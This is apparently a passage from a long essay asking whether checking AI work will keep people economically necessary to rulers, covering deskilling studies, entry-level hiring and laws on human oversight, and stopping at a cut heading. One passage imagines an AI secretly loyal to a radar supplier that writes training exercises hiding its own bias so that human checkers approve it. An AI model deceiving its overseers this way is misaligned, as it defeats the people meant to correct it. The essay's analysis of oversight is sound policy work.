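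Checkers also need time. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe companies where someone who knows little about a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes let a report through. Their evidence is a panel discussion with managers rather than measurements. But if each report takes four hours to correct, an expert can check only two in an eight-hour day, while one colleague with AI can produce sixteen or more.

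As AI improves, each remaining error can also take longer to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on a test simulating weeks of office work, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would catch only by comparing several sources. Ethan Mollick, who has written about AI at work for years, had the same impression of a newer model. He says in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

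People can't reliably spot good forgeries at a glance either. American adults could identify images from early versions of the Midjourney image generator about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to Epoch AI.

Finally, a checker must be free to disagree. Fear of the ruler can discourage disagreement, and in a democracy office rules can have a similar effect. If a benefits officer has to write a page of reasons to overrule the AI but only has to sign her name to agree, she will probably agree too often. Her superiors might then take the low rate of disagreement as proof that the AI is reliable.

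### What happened in chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but for many years people could still improve on the machines' play. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were far weaker players than their chess programs, but they were good at directing the programs and deciding which to trust. In a similar tournament in 2014, teams of people and machines won 53 games and machines playing alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016).

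That contribution lasted for well over a decade after people stopped being better than the programs, but it has since almost disappeared. The programs improved until a player who overruled one was nearly always making a mistake, much as in the bottom row of the table above. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all top games now end in draws.

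The same may become true of some political questions. AI systems already do about as well as professional forecasters in contests on the platform Metaculus. Human experts' political predictions are also fairly easy to beat. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and simple statistical rules were more accurate.

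People could keep a role in treaty-making for longer than in chess. In chess, unlike in treaty negotiations, both players see the whole board and agree on what counts as winning, and a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. An AI can't learn from millions of real treaties, and any simulation of them would depend on somebody's assumptions about how foreign governments behave. A diplomat may also hear things in private that her counterpart would never say to a machine that records everything. However, she can't learn from millions of treaties either, so her judgement may be no better than the AI's, even if it is different.

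A chess player can find out whether he still helps his program by playing a few hundred games, overruling it in some and not in others. A ruler can't run that test on treaties, so he could keep experts who add nothing or dismiss experts who still catch errors.

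## Whether the skill to check survives when AI does the work

The engineer who notices a wrong radar range probably spent years calculating ranges as a junior. If AI now does those calculations, her successors may never learn to spot such mistakes. Premise 3 of the verification argument could then be true today but false in twenty years, unless somebody pays to keep training people in the skill.

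### A model of vanishing expertise

Catalini and colleagues build this worry into their economic model of AGI. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check the result is

c_H = w · t_fb / S

where w is the checker's wage, t_fb is the feedback delay and S is her stock of experience. A long delay is expensive because the checker stays answerable for a mistake until it comes to light, even if the check took her only an afternoon. Experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. At the same wage, an engineer with twice the experience checks for half the cost.

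The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can check at an acceptable cost. If AI can cheaply do 90% of tasks and people can affordably check 50%, the gap is 40 percentage points. Even a gap of zero can be dangerous, because the tasks AI can do may not be the ones people can check. If AI can do 50% of tasks and people can check 50%, but only 25% are in both groups, then AI can do another 25% that nobody can afford to check.

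Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI for such tasks anyway, because much of the harm from a hidden mistake falls on other people. A ruler has less reason to use AI this way for his air defences, since he suffers too if they fail. An autocrat might still do it where only his subjects would suffer.

Experience has to come from somewhere, and in the model it comes from doing things:

yearly change in S = T_m + T_sim − d·S

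Here T_m is the share of people's time that goes to routine work, T_sim is the share that goes to simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades or goes out of date. If these stay constant, experience settles at

S* = (T_m + T_sim) / d

Suppose that d is 0.1, so a tenth of all experience disappears each year, and that people used to spend 80% of their time on routine work. The table shows what happens when AI takes over most of that work:

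| | Routine work | Simulated practice | Experience (S*) | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| AI does most routine work | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Half of the lost work replaced by practice | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.6 |
| All of it replaced by practice | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8 | 1 |

Catalini and colleagues call the decline in the second row the Missing Junior Loop. Automation frees exactly the time people would need for practice, but practice produces nothing to sell, so somebody has to pay for it. The practice also has to be realistic. In a fuller version of the model, an hour of practice counts for only a fraction σ of an hour of real work. At σ = 0.5, people would have to practise for 120% of their working time to make up for the lost work.

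With these numbers, experience would fall slowly, from 8 to about 5.6 after five years, 4.2 after ten and 2.8 after twenty, and rebuilding it would take just as long. An elected leader who let AI replace a ministry's junior staff would see most of the savings during a four-year term and leave most of the damage to a successor.

### How far to trust the model

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their model from data. They also assume, rather than derive, that people do less routine work as AI gets better at it.

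The result that less experience makes checking more expensive depends on fixed wages. In an extension of the model, wages rise faster than experience (w = w₀S^ζ, with ζ greater than 1), so the cost of checking becomes w₀ · t_fb · S^(ζ−1), which rises with experience. If ζ is 1.5, a fall in experience from 8 to 2 halves the cost of checking instead of quadrupling it. Nobody has measured ζ for the people a ruler would hire. An autocrat who can dictate salaries might avoid paying so much more for experience, but an elected government has to compete with banks and AI companies for staff. A cheap check by a novice may also be a bad one, and the formula has no separate term for how many errors the checker catches.

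The equation also leaves out what people learn by checking. Suppose an hour of checking teaches half as much as an hour of routine work, and people who used to spend 20% of their time checking now spend 80%. Experience would fall from 9 to 6, and the cost of checking would rise by half rather than fourfold. How much the cost rises therefore depends heavily on whether people can learn a job by correcting a machine that does it.

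Catalini and colleagues describe another process, the Codifier's Curse, that affects existing experts. When the engineer corrects a radar range and notes that the AI failed to account for heavy rain, she produces training data that helps the next AI work without her. She could refuse to write such notes, but another engineer would probably accept the money for them. At first the ruler benefits because his AI stops making that mistake. Over time, though, the Missing Junior Loop makes good checkers rarer, while the Codifier's Curse removes the errors they know how to find. The remaining errors are more likely to be ones nobody has seen before.

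### Do people lose skills after working with AI?

The most direct evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies with software that marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, August 2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

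This is a large drop for such experienced people. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was not randomised, and according to the review, the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the change. Centres with higher detection rates at the start had larger drops, which surprised the researchers. This could be due to chance, because a centre that had an unusually good three months would tend to fall back afterwards.

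Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
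| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish result is consistent with a fall of 11% to 47% in the odds of finding a growth, and the result for experienced Norwegian doctors is consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Both could be right if the true loss is modest. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had no comparison group that trained without AI, so we can't tell whether they would have improved more on their own. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

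In both countries, the doctors kept doing the procedure themselves. A ruler's future checkers might never do the work, in which case they might not learn the skill needed to check it.

### Do people learn if AI helps them from the start?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of them with several years of experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half were given an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a checker needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

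How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
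| Had AI repeatedly find and fix faults | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious. Still, the two people who learned the most did roughly what a good checker does, which is some reason to think that people can learn by checking. Those who learned the least had AI do the checking for them. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o in a chat window, and they expect people to learn even less from AI agents that do the work with little prompting.

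Other experiments also suggest that AI can help or harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week, and it was concentrated among people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they had to work alone. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved performance at the time but lowered it afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints.

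These experiments lasted hours or days, but expertise takes years to develop. Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer learners in a demanding field practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with heavy AI use, but it doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

For a ruler, this is fairly encouraging. AI doesn't have to stop people from learning, and a school that made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer could probably avoid much of the harm. But many people will take the answer if left to themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, the researchers gave stricter warnings, and about a quarter still used it.

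### The juniors nobody hired

People also have to be hired before they can learn on the job. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that retrains workers. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

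According to the report, AI may not explain the whole shortfall, since interest rates also rose and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The figure also depends on what counts as normal growth. Although Levanon also works at the Burning Glass Institute, his *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 2015 to 2019 trend and gets a shortfall twice as large. RAISE US may have an interest in the subject, since its backers include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı*.

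Figures for young workers fit the Missing Junior Loop more closely. JBizNews' *New Grads Face The Tightest Entry-Level Labor Market In Years* reports a Stanford Digital Economy Lab finding that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, while older workers in similar positions gained jobs. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* cites a June 2026 report by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy PwC that puts the fall at 16%. New graduates now make up 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, down from 15% before the pandemic, according to the investment firm SignalFire, as cited by the Minnesota careers service CareerForce.

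Other data show no decline. North Dallas Gazette's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports a University of Maryland study of 155 million American job advertisements, which found that the share for beginners had risen and that industries adopting more AI tended to seek more beginners. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives, in which 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they hired more beginners in 2025 and only 13% said they hired fewer. An advertisement isn't a hire, and executives may prefer to report good news, so I would give more weight to the employment figures. But those figures can't show that AI caused the fall, and none of these sources measures whether there are fewer skilled people yet.

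Companies have a reason to let the skill to check AI's work decline, even if they know they will miss it. Express Employment Professionals' *New Express Survey* (2026) found that 79% of hiring managers called entry-level jobs essential or very important for developing future talent at their companies. Yet 60% said it was more efficient to give entry-level tasks to AI than to hire and train someone. A company that trains a junior for five years may lose her to a competitor that trained nobody, so each company would rather leave the training to others.

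### Training a corps on purpose

A state can avoid this trap more easily than a company can. It benefits from a trained engineer whether she works in the defence or transport ministry, and it can require her to serve for ten years in return for her education, as many armed forces already do with officers. So expertise might survive in government even if it disappears from the labour market. A thousand checkers paid $200,000 a year would cost $200 million a year, which most governments could afford.

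Airlines have pilots practise engine failures in simulators because real failures are too rare and too dangerous to learn from. Serious AI errors may become equally rare, so a ministry could hide mistakes in old radar bids and have trainees look for them. Each trainee would learn within minutes whether she had found them all. She could also calculate some ranges by hand before seeing the AI's figures. The academy would have to supervise this work closely, because many of Shen and Tamkin's volunteers cheated.

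Catalini and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much practice such a corps would need. In the model, a person's capacity to check is her experience multiplied by the share of her time that she spends checking. If she does no routine work and practises for a share p of her time, her experience settles at p/d, and her capacity is p(1 − p)/d. With d still at 0.1, this gives:

| Time in practice | Time spent checking | Experience | Capacity to check |
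|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 8 | 1.6 |

A ruler who wanted the most checking for his money would therefore have the corps practise half the time. For the hardest questions he might prefer the third row, because four novices may not be able to replace one expert. Either way, he would be paying people to spend much of their working lives on exercises. An elected government might find this hard to defend when it needs to cut spending, especially if the corps had found nothing serious for several years. An autocrat can ignore complaints about the spending but has to worry more about whether the corps is loyal.

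Premise 3 holds if rulers deliberately train checkers, but this does little for most people. A ruler who depends on the ordinary labour market for checkers has a reason to keep millions of junior jobs in existence. Once he has an academy to train checkers, he can let those jobs go. He would still need promising recruits, which gives him a reason to fund schools but not to keep clerks and junior analysts in work.

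### What a simulator can't teach

Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that simulated practice can bring people up to the current frontier of knowledge but not beyond it, because AI can also learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly. As Wei's verifier's law would predict, the skills that an academy teaches best are likely to be the ones for which a ruler least needs people. He might still want people with those skills if he suspects that every available AI serves someone else.

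Whoever writes the exercises can only include mistakes they can imagine. Trainees would get good at finding miscalculated ranges and forged invoices but might miss a new kind of error. The problem is worse if AI writes the exercises, which would be the cheap way to produce thousands of them. An AI secretly loyal to a radar supplier could leave out every example of the bias in its real rankings, so trainees would pass their exams and then approve those rankings.

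A single simulator could also make the checkers too similar to catch one another's mistakes. An engineer who trained in a shipyard and one who trained at an airport will worry about different things, but a hundred graduates of the same course may all overlook the same fault, as copies of one AI model do. The ruler could reduce this risk by running several academies with different teachers, but that would cost more.

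The academy will also lose its experienced teachers. Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors learn by working beside an expert and seeing which few facts she looks at and which she ignores. The academy's first students could learn this from engineers who had spent decades designing radars. Those engineers will retire, and the students who replace them as teachers will have designed radars only in exercises.

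Real projects also go wrong in ways that nobody planned. An engineer may learn that salt air corrodes a connector only after the radar has spent three winters on a coast. If AI designs the next generation of radars with parts that no person has worked with, the academy's old cases will go out of date faster, which means a higher d in the model. If d doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, a checker who practised 80% of the time would have an experience of 4 instead of 8.

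Trainees in simulated treaty talks would learn to do well against the simulation designer's guesses about foreign governments. They could study real treaties instead, but then they would be reading about other people's decisions.

The ruler could keep some real work for people, and have the corps negotiate minor agreements or design one radar in ten without AI. This would expose its members to surprises that no exercise contains, but the ruler would have to accept some worse agreements and radars for the sake of training.

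## Human checks required by law or for accountability

Even if the minister's AI always ranked radar bids correctly, and everyone knew it, the minister could still need a person in the process. A losing bidder could sue the ministry, and the court would want someone to explain the decision. If the radar later proved unpopular, parliament might want to dismiss someone over it.

### A better answer, or someone to answer for it

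A ministry may need a person for accuracy, because she improves its decisions. It may also need her for accountability, because someone has to sign the decisions, defend them in court, and lose her job or pay damages if they were negligent. The verification argument is about accuracy, and its premise 2 fails if machines can do the checking. Even then, the ministry could need a person for accountability, because an AI has no money, career or liberty to lose.

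The person who finds mistakes is often not the person who answers for them. An anonymous referee can find a mistake in a scientific paper without being held responsible for the ones she missed. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions he never saw, so accountability doesn't require a checker for every decision. Parliament can likewise hold one minister responsible for a million AI outputs, and a court can order the company that built the AI to pay.

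Accountability can still improve accuracy, since people who might be punished have a reason to take care. A reviewer who thinks only of her own interests will check an AI output carefully if

e · t · F > c

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, t is the chance that someone traces a missed error to her, F is the penalty and c is what a careful check costs her. Suppose that a careful check finds every error and costs her an hour, which she values at $100. If the AI is wrong once in 20 outputs and half of all missed errors lead back to her, the penalty has to exceed $4,000. If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, it has to exceed $2 million, which few officials could pay. As AI improves, a duty to check therefore tends to become a duty to sign.

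Airports address a similar problem with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether the screeners notice. If a ministry planted an error in one ranking out of 20 and always knew who had missed it, a penalty of just over $2,000 for missing it would be enough.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the most detailed rules on human oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse the system's output and stop it. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border agencies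 from this requirement if it would be disproportionate.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing it took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards to follow before the duties began. Even then, the Act will not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably will not cover AI that ranks radar bids.

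Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes on its own. A bank might try to get round this by having an employee approve whatever a credit score suggests. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

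China's rules mainly protect the state. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that its regulations on generative AI and on AI-made video and speech require human review of politically sensitive functions. Rules from March 2022 also require platforms to have staff who can intervene in recommendation algorithms, so that front pages and trending lists show content in line with "mainstream" values. A reviewer who answers to the regulator will worry more about leaving up a forbidden post than about deleting a harmless one. However, these duties may not always create work for people, because the rules on AI-made video and speech let companies vet user inputs and system outputs by either technical or human means.

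Directive 3000.09, the main US military policy on autonomous weapons, requires these weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023. Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, was then the Pentagon official presenting the directive's latest update.

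President Trump ordered another update in June 2026 through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties when they use AI, but doesn't require anyone to review individual outputs. A Pentagon instruction on software that took effect in September 2026 also keeps developers fully accountable for code that AI writes, but it requires a person to approve any AI change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

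Congress has considered writing more of this into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. It would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate framework would pass. The House version did address a gap in the directive, which concentrates on weapons that select and attack targets. It would have the Pentagon set guidelines for AI that only recommends targets or plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

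The newest and vaguest commitment comes from Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader account published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

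*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The person "involved" could be a general who questions the whole plan or a lieutenant who presses a button. An earlier promise was narrower but clearer. After Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House said both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

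### Reviewers who can't do the job

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made by algorithms alone, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule them, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from experiments like those on automation bias that people mostly can't do what these policies require.

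Green argued that the policies can therefore do harm. A government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the algorithm then ruins someone's life, the blame falls on that official rather than on the people who chose the algorithm. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve both before the agency could use the algorithm.

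Later proposals try to specify what a reviewer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions: enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A reviewer with 20 seconds per case lacks adequate access to information, and one who fears dismissal may not have suitable intentions. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes checking the overseers too, using safeguards from democratic government such as limited terms of office and collective decisions.

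The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would turn some of these ideas into duties. The military would have to regularly test whether operators can still identify targets by hand, and let them report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, modelled on those used in aviation. These provisions aim to improve accuracy as well as accountability. But the bill requires a way to stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design", so a designer could argue that a very fast weapon doesn't need one.

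Someone also has to enforce such rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division that teaches staff about the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

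*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, June 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It lists "symbolic safeguards" among six characteristics of authoritarian rule. These are accountability procedures that nobody really enforces, so they make a system look legitimate without constraining it.

One example from Sania and colleagues is Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend people in Gaza as targets. The military said that its analysts checked each recommendation against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent only 20 seconds on each one, to confirm that the target was male. At that speed an analyst could check 180 people an hour. With the reported error rate of 10%, about 18 of them would be misidentified, and the check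 would catch only those who were women. The other example is Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates in thousands of American cities. Police have to record why they search its data, but they often give reasons too vague for anyone to audit the search.

Both examples come from countries with elected governments. By contrast, Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and security services. A ruler may have little use for a sham safeguard unless courts, voters or allies expect a real one. Six systems are too few to establish this, and Sania and colleagues looked only for features that help authoritarian rule. They left features that might restrain it for later work.

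Officials formally shut down only one system, SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. Testing showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city abandoned it after several bias audits. These checks examined the whole system before full deployment, much as Green had recommended, instead of leaving a caseworker to catch its errors one at a time.

### If the ruler can change the law

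In a state bound by law, a duty of human review can keep people employed even if they add no accuracy. It can also give the state a reason to train them. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This demand for people doesn't depend on premise 2, so it could survive after AI systems had learned to check one another. It does depend on the law, and some laws are much easier to change than others:

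| Commitment | Who can drop it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | A proposal from the Commission and majorities in both bodies |
| China's review rules | The regulators that issued them | The approval of the Communist Party leadership |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders | A new directive, unless Congress makes the duty law |
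| The Shenzhen agreement | Either president | Nothing |

Trump's June memorandum shows how easily an executive may be able to remove a requirement for human checks. One sentence of it rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security and the associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from taking people out of the loop on decisions to use nuclear weapons. The rescission removed a written obstacle to automating a nuclear launch, without a vote in Congress, though it doesn't mean that anyone plans to automate one.

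Executives can also work around a legislature that does nothing. A Pentagon team is setting up a new command for autonomous warfare and wants Congress to give it special powers. If Congress doesn't, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to a team memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). And a government can press its suppliers to drop their own conditions. Early in 2026 the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

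An American president who tried to end a legal duty of human review would still face courts, elections and a Congress that controls the budget. An autocrat who controls the courts, elections and legislature can end that duty whenever it becomes inconvenient, which leaves his subjects with little legal protection even though they need it most.

### Someone to blame

An autocrat may still keep reviewers so that he can blame them when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology and its owners much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

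In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention, but also Uber's poor safety culture and inadequate supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided Uber wasn't criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed at her job, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours in case it makes a rare mistake.

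Autocrats can also benefit from having someone to blame. After the scandal in Henan, where officials turned bank depositors' health codes red, the authorities in the city of Zhengzhou punished five officials. The five had misused the system, so the punishment wasn't arbitrary, but it also let the authorities present the affair as a local abuse and keep the health codes in place. Blaming reviewers could likewise help a ruler keep up the panopticon bluff. If police arrest the wrong man, the ruler can insist that the AI was right and a careless analyst misread it.

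A ruler's need for someone to blame gives little support to the verification argument. A scapegoat needs a title and a signature but no particular skill, and an engineer who warned the minister in writing is harder to blame than a clerk who understood nothing. A ruler who wants only a scapegoat therefore has no reason to pay for an official's education. He might get some real checking unintentionally, because officials who have seen colleagues go to prison for approving bad AI reports have a strong reason to read the next one. They might also protect themselves by rejecting every report that carries any risk, and the ruler would then lose much of the AI's benefit.

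## How many people checking would employ

Premise 4 of the verification argument depends on how many people it takes to check the AI's work. In a country with 30 million workers, a few thousand checking jobs would make little difference to most people. To keep most people economically necessary, checking would have to employ millions, or at least give the ruler a reason to educate millions of children.

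### The forecast that work will become control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known optimists about how many people this work would employ. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. They compare the change to the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs once involved manual labour, while factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan makes the stronger forecast that most future tasks will be about controlling AI and specifying what it should do.

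The essay assumes that AI won't become much more capable than people who use AI, and that the change will take decades. It also assumes that companies will keep people in control mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be commercially useful. It leaves out military AI, where a ruler may most need people to check it.

"Control" in the essay covers much more than verification, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't want people to review everything AI does. They think a reviewer who has to approve every action will either start approving without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person only when something looks wrong, and simple AI systems that monitor more capable ones. All of these save human labour. Control could still occupy a growing share of workers, but only if these methods reduced the labour needed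 for control more slowly than AI took over other jobs, or more slowly than the amount of AI work grew.

AI already writes most of the code in software, but *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) argues that writing code was never the main constraint, and that the harder parts are deciding what to build, verifying the result and taking responsibility for it. In the studies it cites, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. It also cites Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

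Narayanan estimates that verifying and delivering software was about a third of the work, and says that this part has expanded as AI took over the coding. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked him whether this might only reflect the current stage of the technology, since within ten years AI agents might reliably test code against a company's needs. The number of people checking a ruler's AI may also not grow as the number of programmers did. People wanted far more software when it became cheaper to write, but a ruler who gets advice on treaties at a tenth of the price won't sign ten times as many treaties.

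Narayanan's later statements also leave less room for checkers than the essay did. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting, but he says this holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. Checking a radar's range against a written requirement is such a task, so people would keep only the checks that nobody can specify in advance. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, say that AI research leans towards automation partly because of economic incentives. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 forecast, which relied mainly on market forces to create control work.

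Critics mostly dispute the assumption about capability. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, but sees no reason for progress to stop there. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that people with AI outperform AI almost by definition if every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. In chess, that stopped being true in any useful sense once players could only make their programs worse. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that most work isn't like chess, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems have since matched professional forecasters, which doesn't refute the prediction but makes it much less safe than it was in 2025.

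### What a sample can show

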